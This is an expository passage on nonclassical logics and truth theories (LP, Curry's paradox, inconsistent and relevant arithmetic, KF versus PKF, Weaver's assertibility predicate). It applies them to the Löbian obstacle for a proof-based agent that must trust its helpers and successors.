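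Most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning where no contradiction is involved. Diderik Batens's adaptive logics therefore apply disjunctive syllogism provisionally and withdraw the conclusion if a contradiction turns up. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the premises p, ¬p ∨ r, ¬r ∨ s, ¬s and s ∨ q. A reasoner first infers q from ¬s and s ∨ q. It then infers r from p and ¬p ∨ r, and s from r and ¬r ∨ s. Because s contradicts the premise ¬s, it has to withdraw q. This approach suits a program that maintains a database better than one that controls a dam, because a program can delete a database entry but cannot undo opening a gate. There may also be no procedure that eventually confirms every valid conclusion, so the program might not know when a conclusion is final.

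### Curry's paradox

An obvious repair is to add a second conditional, →, that detaches, meaning that modus ponens holds for it. A paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942 limits what other properties this conditional can have. For any sentence A, let C be the sentence True("C") → A, which amounts to "if this sentence is true, then A". Priest gives the derivation in Inference.

| Line | Derived sentence | Reason |
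|---|---|---|
| 1 | True("C") ↔ (True("C") → A) | T-schema for C |
| 2 | True("C") → (True("C") → A) | line 1, left to right |
| 3 | True("C") → A | contraction |
| 4 | True("C") | line 3, and line 1 right to left, with modus ponens |
| 5 | A | modus ponens, on lines 3 and 4 |

The derivation doesn't use negation, so tolerating contradictions doesn't block it. If A is the sentence Safe, the dam program proves Safe for every gate. LP itself blocks the derivation because modus ponens is invalid for its conditional, ⊃. When the conditional is ⊃ and A has the value f, C gets the value b, so lines 3 and 4 are assertible and only the last step fails.

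A logic therefore cannot combine the full T-schema with a conditional that allows both detachment and contraction. This excludes some logics that would otherwise suit an agent well. Newton da Costa's systems, for example, can mark a sentence as consistent and restore explosion for it, so an agent could state that a is not a glut. But their conditional allows both detachment and contraction. Priest rules them out as a basis for unrestricted set theory for this reason, and the same argument applies to truth.

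The other option is to give up contraction, the rule that lets a reasoner use one premise twice. Ordinary arithmetic relies on this rule constantly. For example, to get from x = y to x + x = y + y, we use x = y once to replace the first x and again to replace the second. Slaney (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory*, describes the effect on arithmetics built on relevant logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusion. With contraction, a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d, so 0 = 2 implies 0 = 4. Without contraction, the two differences must be equal, so 0 = 2 implies 1 = 3 but not 0 = 4. In 2021, Priest suspected that many standard results of number theory would be unprovable in contraction-free arithmetics, which few people had investigated.

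### A paraconsistent tiling agent

In April 2015 someone posting as IAFF User 4 applied LP to the Löbian obstacle in *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists. The draft's system, PA*, is Peano arithmetic with LP as its logic and a T-schema that PA* itself can prove. The central claim is that PA* proves its own soundness schema, including the general form "for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)". A consistent classical system can't prove all of this about itself, whatever its axioms.

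If the conditional in the schema is ⊃, however, the agent can prove the schema but can't use it. The dam program has □Safe from its helper's report and □Safe ⊃ Safe from the schema. In LP, these imply only that either Safe holds or Safe both is and is not provable. A parent judging a child has the same difficulty, because it must chain b ⊃ □(b ⊃ G) with □(b ⊃ G) ⊃ (b ⊃ G), and LP doesn't allow that either.

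In the discussion thread *Tiling Agents*, a commenter asked whether LP⊃, an extension of LP, would work instead. IAFF User 4 answered that any extension would do unless it was subject to Curry's paradox. User 4 thought that the T-schema held for the conditional of the logic RM3, and so should also hold in LP⊃, which can express the same things. But Curry's paradox rules out the T-schema for RM3's conditional. The truth table in Tedder's *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics* (2021) makes A → B f whenever A is assertible and B is not, so the conditional detaches. It also contracts, because whenever A → B is f, so is A → (A → B). A Curry sentence ending in 0 = 1 then has no possible value, because the table makes it f if it is assertible and t if it is f.

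The same commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA*. IAFF User 4 replied that some step must fail, since LP doesn't prove everything and the T-schema holds, but admitted that this answer was unsatisfactory. The user guessed that the sentence "if A and A → B, then B" fails or, more likely, that the self-referential sentence Löb's proof needs might not exist in a paraconsistent setting. Neither guess is right for the material conditional. The first sentence is a classical tautology, so LP keeps it and loses only the corresponding rule, modus ponens. Self-reference comes from facts about substituting numbers into formulas, and Priest uses it freely in inconsistent arithmetic. In the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem, the steps that fail are the ones that use modus ponens or chain implications.

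Another commenter asked a more practical question: if the agent proves that an action leads to the goal, is the goal guaranteed to be reached? The commenter also asked whether a proof in PA* ensured truth for some class of sentences, and whether the agent would do better than one using PA plus an axiom asserting the consistency of the resulting system. That system is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. IAFF User 4's two replies in the thread don't address these questions.

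An argument by Priest suggests that the guarantee fails even for simple calculations. Let U be the system's Gödel sentence, ¬□U. Its soundness instance, □U ⊃ U, is ¬□U ∨ U. Since U is ¬□U, this is "U or U", so the system proves U. Let c be the code of that proof. The system can verify by a finite calculation that c codes a proof of U, which establishes □U and contradicts U. But U implies that no number codes a proof of U, so the system also proves that c does not, and one of these two theorems about c is false. PA* may still do better than the commenter's inconsistent system in that it doesn't prove everything.

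The remaining dispute concerned what the agent should do with a contradiction. The draft proposed that the agent could respond "upon realizing the contradiction". A commenter objected that the formal agent doesn't realise anything. It performs a if it finds a proof of a → G, whatever else it could prove. The commenter suggested a stricter test,

(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G),

but suspected that it would bring back the old difficulties, since it is hard to say "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic. IAFF User 4 thought the test might work, on the grounds that it requires a → G to be true only, and that a parent could prove whatever the child could. The author even came to think that paraconsistent agents need it, because otherwise they would do things they could prove would not achieve the goal.

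The truth tables support the commenter's suspicion. With the material conditional, ¬(a ⊃ ¬G) is equivalent to a ∧ G, so the agent would have to prove that it will perform the action and reach the goal before deciding to act. The test also doesn't exclude gluts, because it can be asserted when a is t and G is b. A program could instead look for a proof of a ⊃ G and check that a ⊃ ¬G has no proof, but an unlimited search may never establish that no such proof exists.

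### Inconsistent arithmetic

Priest's inconsistent arithmetics are worked-out examples of theories that contain their own soundness schema. To build one, we choose a starting point n and a period p in the ordinary numbers, and treat any two numbers from n onwards as the same object if they differ by a multiple of p. With n = 10 and p = 6, the numbers 0 to 9 behave normally, and 10 to 15 form a cycle in which 15 + 1 is 10. The equation 10 = 16 is true, because both numerals now name one object, and also false, because they named different numbers before the merger. The equation 10 = 10 is also both true and false, because the object that 10 names is a merger of different numbers. But 0 = 0 is only true, and 0 = 1 is only false.

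Merging numbers can add a truth value to a sentence but never removes one. Tedder calls this the most important fact about inconsistent models of arithmetic in LP. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic therefore remains assertible, including Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. The theory is also decidable, because with only sixteen objects, "for every x" is a finite conjunction, and a program can compute the value of any sentence from the tables.

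This looks better than PA in deductive power and computability, but the program's answers are of limited use. If A is not a theorem, then A is false of the ordinary numbers, because every truth is a theorem. If A is a theorem, it may still be false of them, so the program must also check ¬A. Even that doesn't always settle the question, since both 10 + 6 = 10 and its negation are theorems. There must be infinitely many such cases however large n is. Otherwise a program could list the exceptions and decide every question of ordinary arithmetic, which no program can do.

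Every instance of the soundness schema □A ⊃ A, which is ¬□A ∨ A, is a theorem. If A is a theorem, so is ¬□A ∨ A. If A is not a theorem, ¬□A is a truth of arithmetic and therefore a theorem, so ¬□A ∨ A is again a theorem. But Priest warns that in this second case □A may be a theorem as well. Let p be 1, so that all numbers from n onwards are the same object. Let E be a conjunction of enough copies of 0 = 0 that its code is larger than n, and build F from 0 = 1 in the same way. E is a theorem, so □E is a truth of arithmetic and therefore a theorem. The codes of E and F are the same object, so □F is a theorem too, although F is not. The theory also contains □F ⊃ F, and this is harmless only because modus ponens fails, so F does not follow.

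Priest suggests that contradictions might begin only at numbers too large to mean anything to people. But the numbers that encode proofs are very large, so an agent reasoning about proofs would be among the first to encounter these contradictions.

A designer would also have to choose among many such arithmetics. *Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I* (Priest, 1997) classified the finite models, and *A Note on Priest’s Finite Inconsistent Arithmetics* (Paris and Pathmanathan, 2008) corrected the classification, which had included arithmetics that cannot exist. *On LP-Models of Arithmetic* (Paris and Sirokofskich, 2008) refuted Priest's conjecture that essentially all the models come from merging numbers. These theories all contain every truth of ordinary arithmetic, so a designer cannot use those truths to choose among them.

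Priest argues for taking such theories seriously because mathematicians already trust their own proofs. He holds that "prove" partly means that whatever one proves is true, so the soundness schema for informal proof is informally provable. People with finite brains teach and learn the practice of proof, so he infers that some axiom system captures it. If so, the argument about U shows that arithmetic is inconsistent. A classical logician can agree that people trust their proofs but deny that any one fixed system they can prove sound captures everything they would accept. People could also have learned standards of proof that are slightly unsound.

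Stewart Shapiro objected in 2002 that such a theory misdescribes its own proofs. If c codes an actual proof of U, a routine check confirms this, yet the theory also proves that c codes no such proof. Shapiro considered and rejected three responses, which were to stop calling the theory sound, to deny that its formula for "x codes a proof of y" describes real proofs, or to hold that c both codes and does not code a proof. Priest accepts the third. In LP, verifying A and verifying ¬A are separate tasks, so someone who has found that 10 = 10 is true must still ask whether 10 ≠ 10 is also true. On his view, a proof can differ from itself, just as 10 does. Shapiro added that PA would then be inconsistent too, because it represents every mechanical calculation. Priest replies that because PA is consistent, it would represent only part of what is true about calculation.

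Priest also allows that the ink marks representing a proof may behave consistently even if the abstract proof does not. An agent's proofs are patterns in memory, and its checker either accepts c or rejects it. The agent needs to predict which, and it can't do so from a theory that contains both verdicts. The theory also can't settle a bet on whether c codes a proof, since both sides could claim to have won. The agent would need some other, consistent theory to predict its checker.

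### Relevant arithmetic

Robert Meyer's relevant arithmetic, R#, keeps a usable conditional and gives up the full T-schema. It combines the axioms of PA with the relevant logic R, whose conditional → satisfies modus ponens and contraction. Like LP, R does not allow explosion.

Meyer (1976), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, showed that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R#, with a proof short enough to check on paper. The proof uses a model with just two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. An equation has the value b if its two sides are the same number and f otherwise, and → follows the RM3 table. All the axioms are assertible in this model, even the one stating that 0 is not the successor of any number. In the model 0 is the successor of 1, but the equation expressing this has the value b, and so does its negation. The rules of inference lead only from assertible sentences to assertible ones, and 0 = 1 has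 the value f, so R# does not prove it. Slaney repeats the construction with other cycles of numbers, which shows that R# proves no false equation between numerals.

Gentzen needed induction up to ε₀ to prove PA consistent, whereas R# can carry out Meyer's argument itself. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second theorem, because a theory based on R could prove some other contradiction without proving 0 = 1. Meyer concedes that R# cannot prove itself free of contradictions. An agent using R# could therefore know that a helper with the same axioms never proves a wrong sum. But it would have no such assurance about statements more complicated than equations, and Safe is probably one of these.

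David Hilbert hoped to prove by elementary means that mathematics is free of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* concludes from Meyer's result that this goal is "largely achievable" with logics that tolerate inconsistency. That conclusion depends on how much mathematics such a logic can recover. Meyer hoped that disjunctive syllogism was admissible in R#, meaning that whenever A ∨ B and ¬A are theorems, B is too. R# would then prove every theorem of PA, because it proves all of PA's axioms and this is the only rule it lacks.

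Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, showed that this hope fails. They considered statements built from equations using only "and", "or" and quantifiers. Any such statement that R# proves also follows from a slightly weakened version of PA, which is true of the complex numbers as well as the natural numbers. They found a statement of this kind that PA proves but that is false of the complex numbers, so R# cannot prove it. Disjunctive syllogism becomes admissible if we add a rule that infers that every number has a property from the infinitely many cases 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no program can check infinitely many premises.

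Fractions cause a second problem. Since 4/6 = 2/3, the equation 4/6 = 1 ought to imply 2/3 = 1. Clearing the denominators, we get theequivalent requirement that 4 = 6 imply 2 = 3. R# does not prove that implication, because in the two-number model 4 = 6 is assertible and 2 = 3 is not. So the model that guarantees correct sums also rules out the usual treatment of fractions in R#.

Slaney describes a stronger system, R♮, which adds the axiom that if 0 is the successor of some number, then 0 = 1. This axiom makes ordinary fractions possible and restores every theorem of PA. It also eliminates every finite model except the one with a single number, in which 0 = 1 is assertible. That model still shows that R♮ does not prove everything, but it cannot show that R♮ never proves a false equation such as 0 = 1. No equally elementary argument could show this, because R♮ contains PA, so a proof that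 R♮ never yields 0 = 1 would also prove PA consistent.

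## How much mathematics a nonclassical truth predicate loses

Relevant arithmetic changes the logic used to reason about numbers. A milder proposal is to keep classical logic for sentences about numbers and weaken it only for sentences that contain the truth predicate. This can still reduce the arithmetic a theory proves, even though number theorists rarely need to call anything true. Logicians have measured the loss exactly in one case, where a classical and a nonclassical theory describe the same truth predicate and the nonclassical one proves fewer theorems about ordinary numbers.

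### Kripke's fixed points

Saul Kripke described this truth predicate in 1975. His construction collects the true sentences in stages, starting from an empty set. At each stage, a sentence enters the set if one of these rules admits it:

- An equation enters if its two sides have the same value, and its negation enters if they differ.
- A ∧ B enters if A and B are both in the set, and ¬(A ∧ B) enters if ¬A or ¬B is.
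- "For every x, A(x)" enters if all its instances are in the set, and its negation enters if the negation of some instance is.
- True("A") enters if A is in the set, and ¬True("A") enters if ¬A is.

Similar rules cover "or", "some" and double negation. The sentence 0 = 0 enters at the first stage, True("0 = 0") at the second, and so on. A sentence stating that everything in this sequence is true can enter only after infinitely many stages, so numbering the stages requires ordinals. Since sentences enter and never leave, the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing. The resulting set is a fixed point, which contains A exactly when it contains True("A").

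The liar sentence λ, which is ¬True("λ"), can enter the set only if ¬λ is already there, and ¬λ can enter only if λ is, so neither ever enters and λ is a gap. Other starting sets give other fixed points. If the starting set contains both λ and ¬λ, for example, both stay and λ is a glut.

### Two theories of one predicate

Solomon Feferman turned Kripke's construction into a theory now called KF, for Kripke–Feferman. KF adds to Peano arithmetic the symbol True and axioms that correspond to the rules above, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". Its logic is classical throughout, and its induction principle covers sentences that contain True.

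Halbach and Horsten (2006) proposed a nonclassical counterpart to KF, called PKF (partial Kripke–Feferman), in *Axiomatizing Kripke’s Theory of Truth*. *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, by Halbach and Nicolai, compares KF with a version of PKF in which sentences about truth obey basic De Morgan logic, which allows gluts, as LP does, and also gaps. "If A then B" still means ¬A ∨ B, so "if A then A" is a gap whenever A is, and PKF does not prove every sentence of that form. Its principles are instead rules of inference, which let us pass from A to True("A") and back for every sentence A. PKF proves excluded middle and everything else in classical logic for sentences without the truth predicate.

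The comparison is fair because the two theories allow the same interpretations of the truth predicate over the ordinary numbers, namely the fixed points. But we can't compare their theorems directly, since KF proves λ ∨ ¬λ and PKF does not. Halbach and Nicolai instead compare the sentences that KF proves to be true with the sentences that PKF proves. KF proves that every theorem of PKF is true, but it also proves the truth of some sentences that are not theorems of PKF, including sentences of pure arithmetic.

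### The size of the gap

A property of ordinals is progressive if an ordinal has it whenever all smaller ordinals do. Transfinite induction up to α is the principle that every ordinal below α has every progressive property. The table shows how far each theory can justify this principle, with PA for comparison.

| Transfinite induction for | KF | PKF | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties that may involve truth | up to any ordinal below ε₀ | up to any ordinal below ω^ω | no truth predicate |
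| Properties in pure arithmetic | up to any ordinal below φ(ε₀, 0) | up to any ordinal below φ(ω, 0) | up to any ordinal below ε₀ |

The ordinal ω^ω is the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on. It is only the second term in the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on, whose limit is ε₀.

The notation in the last row continues this kind of construction. The ordinal φ(1, 0) is ε₀, the first α for which ω^α = α. The ordinals with this property form a series ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and φ(2, 0) is the first α for which ε_α = α. The ordinals with that property form another series, and φ(3, 0) is the first ordinal equal to its own position in it. The limit of φ(1, 0), φ(2, 0), φ(3, 0) and so on is φ(ω, 0), where PKF stops. With KF, the first argument of φ continues past ω through every ordinal below ε₀.

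The first row of the table determines the second. Sentences without the truth predicate are at level 0, sentences that apply it only to level 0 sentences are at level 1, and the levels continue through the ordinals. A theory can use classical logic for a level once it proves that every sentence there is either true or not true. It proves this by transfinite induction along the levels, which KF can carry out for all levels below ε₀ and PKF for all levels below ω^ω.

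Each level adds theorems of arithmetic. With a truth predicate for level 0, we can argue that the axioms of PA are true and its rules preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, all its theorems are then true, and since 0 = 1 is not true, PA is consistent. At the next level, we can make the same argument about the theory we just used.

PKF is therefore much stronger than PA. It proves PA's consistency and Goodstein's theorem, which needs induction only up to ε₀. It cannot prove its own consistency, which KF does prove, or stronger arithmetical statements about the correctness of its proofs.

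These examples all interest mainly logicians. Eastaugh (2018), in *Does nonclassical truth impair mathematical reasoning?*, gives one from ordinary mathematics, a theorem about indecomposable linear orderings. A linear ordering is indecomposable if, whenever we cut it in two, at least one piece contains a copy of the whole. Eastaugh uses work by Antonio Montalbán and Itay Neeman to show that KF is strong enough to account for the theorem and PKF is not. The example counts against the reply that the lost theorems are all artificial, although finding it required specialists in the strength of theorems.

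### The step that fails

Halbach and Nicolai compare KF and PKF with induction in both restricted to sentences without the truth predicate. The restricted KF proves True("A") exactly when the restricted PKF proves A, and neither proves any arithmetic beyond PA's. This rules out a poor choice of truth rules as the reason PKF is weaker.

One direction holds because the restricted KF can prove that each step of a PKF proof preserves truth. For the other direction, suppose the restricted PKF does not prove A. Its logical rules are complete, so some structure satisfies the theory without making A true. (If A is a glut there, turning all the gluts into gaps gives a structure in which A is not true.) Reading the language classically, with the same set of true sentences, gives a model of the restricted KF in which True("A") is false, so the restricted KF does not prove True("A").

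The difference must then come from induction on sentences about truth. In PKF such induction is only a rule: if A(x) entails A(x + 1), then A(0) entails A(n) for every n. The corresponding single sentence, "if A(0), and A(x + 1) whenever A(x), then A(n) for every n", is not valid, because it has no truth value when none of the sentences A(n) has one.

The induction rule still lets PKF prove some transfinite induction. Suppose A is progressive, so that "A holds of everything below ξ" entails "A holds of everything below ξ + 1". Repeating this step with the induction rule takes us from ξ to ξ + ω. Treating that whole move as a single step and repeating it takes us to ξ + ω². Another round gives ξ + ω³, and so on for any particular finite power. PKF never reaches ω^ω because each power needs its own proof.

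Gentzen's argument gets further by making the exponent a variable. Let A⁺(θ) be the sentence

for every ξ, if A holds of everything below ξ, then A holds of everything below ξ + ω^θ.

Gentzen showed that if A is progressive, so is A⁺. Transfinite induction up to α for A⁺ then gives transfinite induction up to ω^α for A. A theory that can repeat this argument, starting from ω, proves transfinite induction up to ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and eventually every ordinal below ε₀.

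*Nonclassical Truth with Classical Strength* (Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico, 2021) presents the proof that A⁺ is progressive, with enough detail to show what PKF lacks. Assuming that A is progressive, the outline of the proof is as follows.

1. Assume that A⁺ holds of every ordinal below θ, and that A holds of every ordinal below ξ.
2. Derive that A holds of every ordinal below ξ + ω^θ.
3. Drop the assumption about ξ and conclude that if A holds of everything below ξ, then A holds of everything below ξ + ω^θ. Since ξ was arbitrary, this is A⁺(θ).

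Step 3 turns an inference into a conditional, which PKF does not permit when the sentences are about truth. For example, the liar sentence λ entails itself, but the conditional ¬λ ∨ λ is a gap when λ is. Step 2 is also a problem, because using A⁺ for the smaller ordinals requires modus ponens, which fails when there are gluts.

The argument does not require excluded middle. Fischer and colleagues point out that it also works in a fragment of intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle but has a conditional that permits both steps.

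Halbach and Nicolai conclude that weakening the logic of truth also affects mathematics. Mathematicians apply induction to any vocabulary, including that of physics or chemistry, without asking for a new justification, and truth would be the only exception. They concede that this argument will not persuade someone who thinks classical logic is wrong for sentences about truth, because that person will regard the lost instances of induction as mistakes. They are arguing against the view that the restriction on induction is too small to matter.

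### What is wrong with KF

The stronger theory has a defect of its own, which is that it proves sentences that it does not prove true. The simplest is λ ∨ ¬λ. KF proves it by classical logic, but it is not true in a fixed point where λ is a gap, so KF cannot prove that it is true. Adding the equivalence λ ↔ ¬True("λ") gives a stranger theorem, which Castaldo and Stern (2023), in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt’s Program*, call counterintuitive:

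(λ ∧ ¬True("λ")) ∨ (¬λ ∧ True("λ")).

Either the liar sentence λ holds and is not true, or it fails to hold and is true. Some versions of KF include an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true. These versions therefore prove both λ and that λ is not true.

An agent that uses KF has trouble endorsing its own reasoning. KF proves λ ∨ ¬λ, where λ is the liar sentence, so if the agent adds the statement "everything KF proves is true", it must accept that either λ or ¬λ is true. KF's axioms make each of these true if the other is, so the agent must accept that both are true. If its version of KF includes the consistency axiom, this is a contradiction. PKF avoids the problem because all its theorems are true in every fixed point over the standard natural numbers. An agent can therefore safely add a rule that lets it infer that a sentence is true if PKF proves it. But the resulting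 theory is stronger than PKF, and the rule covers only what PKF itself proves.

William Reinhardt suggested in the 1980s that we treat KF as an instrument, using it freely but believing a sentence only if KF proves that it is true. Halbach and Horsten argued that this fails because KF's proofs pass through sentences that KF does not prove true, including some of its own axioms, such as "a sentence is true if and only if its double negation is". PKF was meant to capture the trustworthy part of KF directly but turned out to be too weak.

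Castaldo and Stern reply that the trustworthy part should consist of inferences. The inference from A to ¬¬A preserves truth even though the axiom that describes it is not provably true. They show that this works for versions of KF with weaker forms of induction. They expect a similar result for full induction but have not proved it.

### Recovering the lost strength

The most direct repair is to add the missing induction to PKF as axioms. Nicolai does this in *Provably True Sentences Across Axiomatizations of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, adding transfinite induction for sentences about truth up to every ordinal below ε₀. The enlarged theory proves exactly the sentences that KF proves true, which confirms that induction accounts for the whole difference. It is less satisfying as a remedy, because KF derives these principles from ordinary induction, while someone who uses the enlarged PKF has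 to accept them without that argument.

*Iterated reflection over full disquotational truth* (2017) starts from a simpler theory, whose only truth principles are the inferences from A to True("A") and back. It then repeatedly adds principles stating that what the theory has proved so far is correct. This recovers the arithmetical strength of PKF and, with enough repetitions, that of KF. The added principles are better motivated than bare induction axioms, since anyone who accepts a theory has some reason to accept that it is correct. But by Gödel's second theorem the theory cannot prove these principles itself, so repeating the process enough times requires a justification from outside the theory.

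In *The Power of Naive Truth*, Field (2020) concedes that the loss of strength matters and introduces a second predicate, "strongly classical". A strongly classical sentence is either true or not true, and the new predicate itself obeys classical logic. The predicate "strongly classical and true" then satisfies the laws of the classical theory and supports Gentzen's argument. Unrestricted truth remains available for everything else, but reasoning with it is as limited as before, so the regained strength comes from the classical notion of truth that Field has built inside the nonclassical theory.

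Fischer and colleagues instead repair the conditional by using Hannes Leitgeb's logic HYPE, which adds a new conditional → to the logic of PKF. A → B holds at a fixed point if, at that fixed point and every larger one, B holds whenever A does. This conditional permits both modus ponens and step 3 of Gentzen's argument. The resulting theory, KFL, therefore proves transfinite induction for sentences about truth up to every ordinal below ε₀, and proves the same theorems of arithmetic as KF. The two theories still match in this respect when each gains a rule for applying any arithmetical theorem about an arbitrary property to properties that involve truth. Both then reach a much larger ordinal, Γ₀.

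To achieve this, KFL restricts the T-schema. True("A") ↔ A holds for every sentence that doesn't contain the new conditional, including the liar, but not for sentences that do contain the conditional. A full schema would bring back Curry's paradox. The restriction also has a semantic basis, since truth depends on a single fixed point while the new conditional depends on many. One can regard the conditional as a tool for reasoning about truth from outside the language the truth predicate describes, much like PKF's rules of inference. Even so, an agent using KFL will prove many conditionals to which it cannot apply its own truth predicate in the usual way.

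Feferman wrote in 1984 that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in the usual nonclassical logics of truth. Fischer and colleagues propose judging such theories by how much mathematics they can prove. By that measure Feferman's verdict is too harsh even for PKF, which keeps all of classical arithmetic and proves much more than PA. His verdict is fairer for reasoning about truth itself, where PKF lacks a conditional that lets us assume A, derive B and conclude "if A, then B".

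Later work shows that only some logics have this fault. KFL supports Gentzen's argument in full. *Field's Logic of Truth* says that another conditional, which Field had earlier added to Kripke's theory, allows "something very much like sustained ordinary reasoning".

### An agent that needs only elementary arithmetic

The program at the dam would probably never need the missing theorems. To prove that a gate is safe, it needs facts about flow rates, finite calculations and perhaps some simple inductions, all of which PKF handles classically. If it previously used PA, switching to PKF would let it prove more.

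However, the switch would not remove the Löbian obstacle. Safe and □Safe don't contain the truth predicate, so classical logic still holds for both in PKF, and the proof of Löb's theorem works unchanged.

The weaker logic matters more when the program reasons about its helper. Let R be the sentence "every report from the helper is true". If the reports concern only water levels and gates, PKF can prove that each is either true or not true, and the program can use classical reasoning with R. If the helper may also report on the truth of reports, one of them could amount to "this report is not true", and R could be a gap. The program then can't prove even "if R then R", and it can't split an argument into the cases where R holds and where it doesn't. To avoid this, it must show that the reports stay within the levels PKF can handle. That should be easy in practice, since useful reports seldom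 go beyond one or two levels and PKF can handle every level below ω^ω.

The difference in strength also affects which successors an agent can approve. KF can prove that all theorems of PKF are true, so an agent using KF can hand over to a successor using PKF and trust its conclusions about the dam. An agent using PKF cannot do the reverse, because it cannot prove even that KF is consistent. It can still approve successors with weaker theories, such as PA with a fixed number of levels of truth. But like any agent that trusts only weaker theories, it runs out of successors after finitely many rewrites. Adding the levels between ω^ω and ε₀ that PKF lacks would not change this.

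## Giving up excluded middle, introspection or multiplication

Three other proposals address the Löbian obstacle more directly than a new logic of truth does. One weakens the logic of assertion, one weakens arithmetic, and one weakens the logic of knowledge and belief. Each lets an agent derive a general statement about its own reliability, and the value of that statement depends on its exact content.

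### Assertible sentences

In the 2013 paper that sets out the four failures of trust, Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for affirming it. Assertibility goes beyond proof in any fixed system. In *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency* (2015), Weaver points out that anyone who knows that all of PA's theorems are assertible can conclude that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

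Let W(A) mean "A is assertible" (W for "warranted"). Weaver starts with a system S that contains PA and adds the symbol W, which can apply to sentences that themselves contain W. The main new axioms are these:

- Capture. A → W(A), for every sentence A.
- Distribution. W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B)).
- Generalisation. If A(n) is assertible for every number n, then so is "for every n, A(n)".
- The jump axiom. All the other axioms of the system are assertible.

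In Weaver's system, sentences about assertibility follow intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle, while ordinary arithmetic stays classical. The system also omits the release axiom, W(A) → A, which would allow A to be inferred from the assertibility of A. Weaver regards that axiom as circular because it implies that every proof is sound, including proofs that use the axiom.

The diagonal lemma supplies a liar sentence L with L ↔ ¬W(L), and the system refutes it:

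1. Assume L. The equivalence gives ¬W(L), but capture gives W(L). This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. By capture, W(¬L).
3. If W(L) also held, both L and ¬L would be assertible, and so would 0 = 1. Hence W(L) → W(0 = 1).
4. From ¬L and the equivalence, ¬¬W(L).

There is no contradiction, because intuitionistic logic does not let us pass from ¬¬W(L) to W(L). Adding the release axiom would produce one, because W(L) → L and ¬L give ¬W(L), which is equivalent to L. Adding excluded middle instead would let the system prove W(0 = 1), because W(L) implies W(0 = 1) by line 3 and ¬W(L) contradicts line 4. Every sentence would then be assertible, which would make the predicate useless, but without release the system still could not derive 0 = 1. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver accordingly attributes the paradox to the release axiom and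 notes that the contradiction doesn't need excluded middle.

Capture is open to dispute. Arithmetic keeps excluded middle, so capture implies that for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation is assertible. Someone who thinks some arithmetical truths have no possible justification will therefore reject capture.

### What the system proves about itself

Weaver shows that the enlarged system, S_W, proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. The argument is by induction on the length of proofs. The axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, the jump axiom is assertible by capture, and distribution and generalisation ensure that each step of a proof preserves assertibility.

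S_W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can show that, for each number g, it has a proof of "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by generalisation so is the statement that no number codes such a proof. This does not violate Gödel's second theorem, because S_W proves W(S_W is consistent), not that S_W is consistent. Similarly, if S is PA, S_W cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but it can prove that this is assertible.

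The new predicate doesn't change which arithmetical sentences the system proves. S_W proves everything that S proves. It proves no additional arithmetical sentences because, as Weaver notes, any model of S becomes a model of S_W if we count every sentence as assertible.

A second theorem shows that the predicate W has some content. If the axioms of S are true and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S_W proves none of A, W(A), W(W(A)), and so on. Weaver's proof builds a list of rejected sentences in stages. False equations go on the list at stage 0, but no sentence of the form W(A) does. W(A) goes on at the stage after A. A conditional goes on at the first stage where its second half is on the list and its first half is not. No axiom ever goes on the list, and modus ponens never leads from sentences off the list to one on it, so no theorem is on the list. W(0 = 1) goes on at stage 1,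 so it is not a theorem. Neither is the release instance W(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which goes on at stage 0 because 0 = 1 is on the list then and W(0 = 1) is not.

### Is "assertible" enough to license action?

Weaver's remedy for the four failures of trust is a rule that whenever A permits an action, W(A) permits it too. The dam program proves □Safe from its helper's report, infers W(Safe), and opens the gate without ever proving that assertible sentences are true. In MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver describes accepting a proof that a proof exists as "stipulating" that this is good enough. The rule for W is a stipulation of the same kind.

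The system cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver defends this on the grounds that we have no external guarantee that the axioms we come to accept will always be consistent. But the system also refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible, because by line 3 above, ¬W(0 = 1) would imply ¬W(L), which contradicts line 4. So it proves ¬¬W(0 = 1). Since W(0 = 1) implies W(B) for every B, it also proves ¬¬W(B) for every B, including "opening this gate will flood the town". The licensing rule must therefore require a proof of W(Safe) itself, because a rule that accepted ¬¬W(Safe) would let the program open every gate.

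The argument for the rule depends on what the designers know. If the axioms of S are true and Safe is an arithmetical statement about the program's model of the river, the second theorem guarantees that the program proves W(Safe) only if Safe is true. The designers can rely on that guarantee, although the program can't prove it.

S_W can license every action even when the axioms of S are consistent. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", a theory that is consistent if PA is. S_W then proves that it can prove 0 = 1, so it proves W(0 = 1) and licenses every action. An ordinary proof-based agent with the same axioms would have some false beliefs but would not license every action.

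Some of Weaver's systems also have a release rule, which infers A once the system has proved W(A). If we add this rule to S_W, the new system proves that S_W is consistent. But it can't prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because it would then also prove its own consistency. For a proof that uses the rule k times, it can show only that the conclusion holds with k + 1 W's in front of it.

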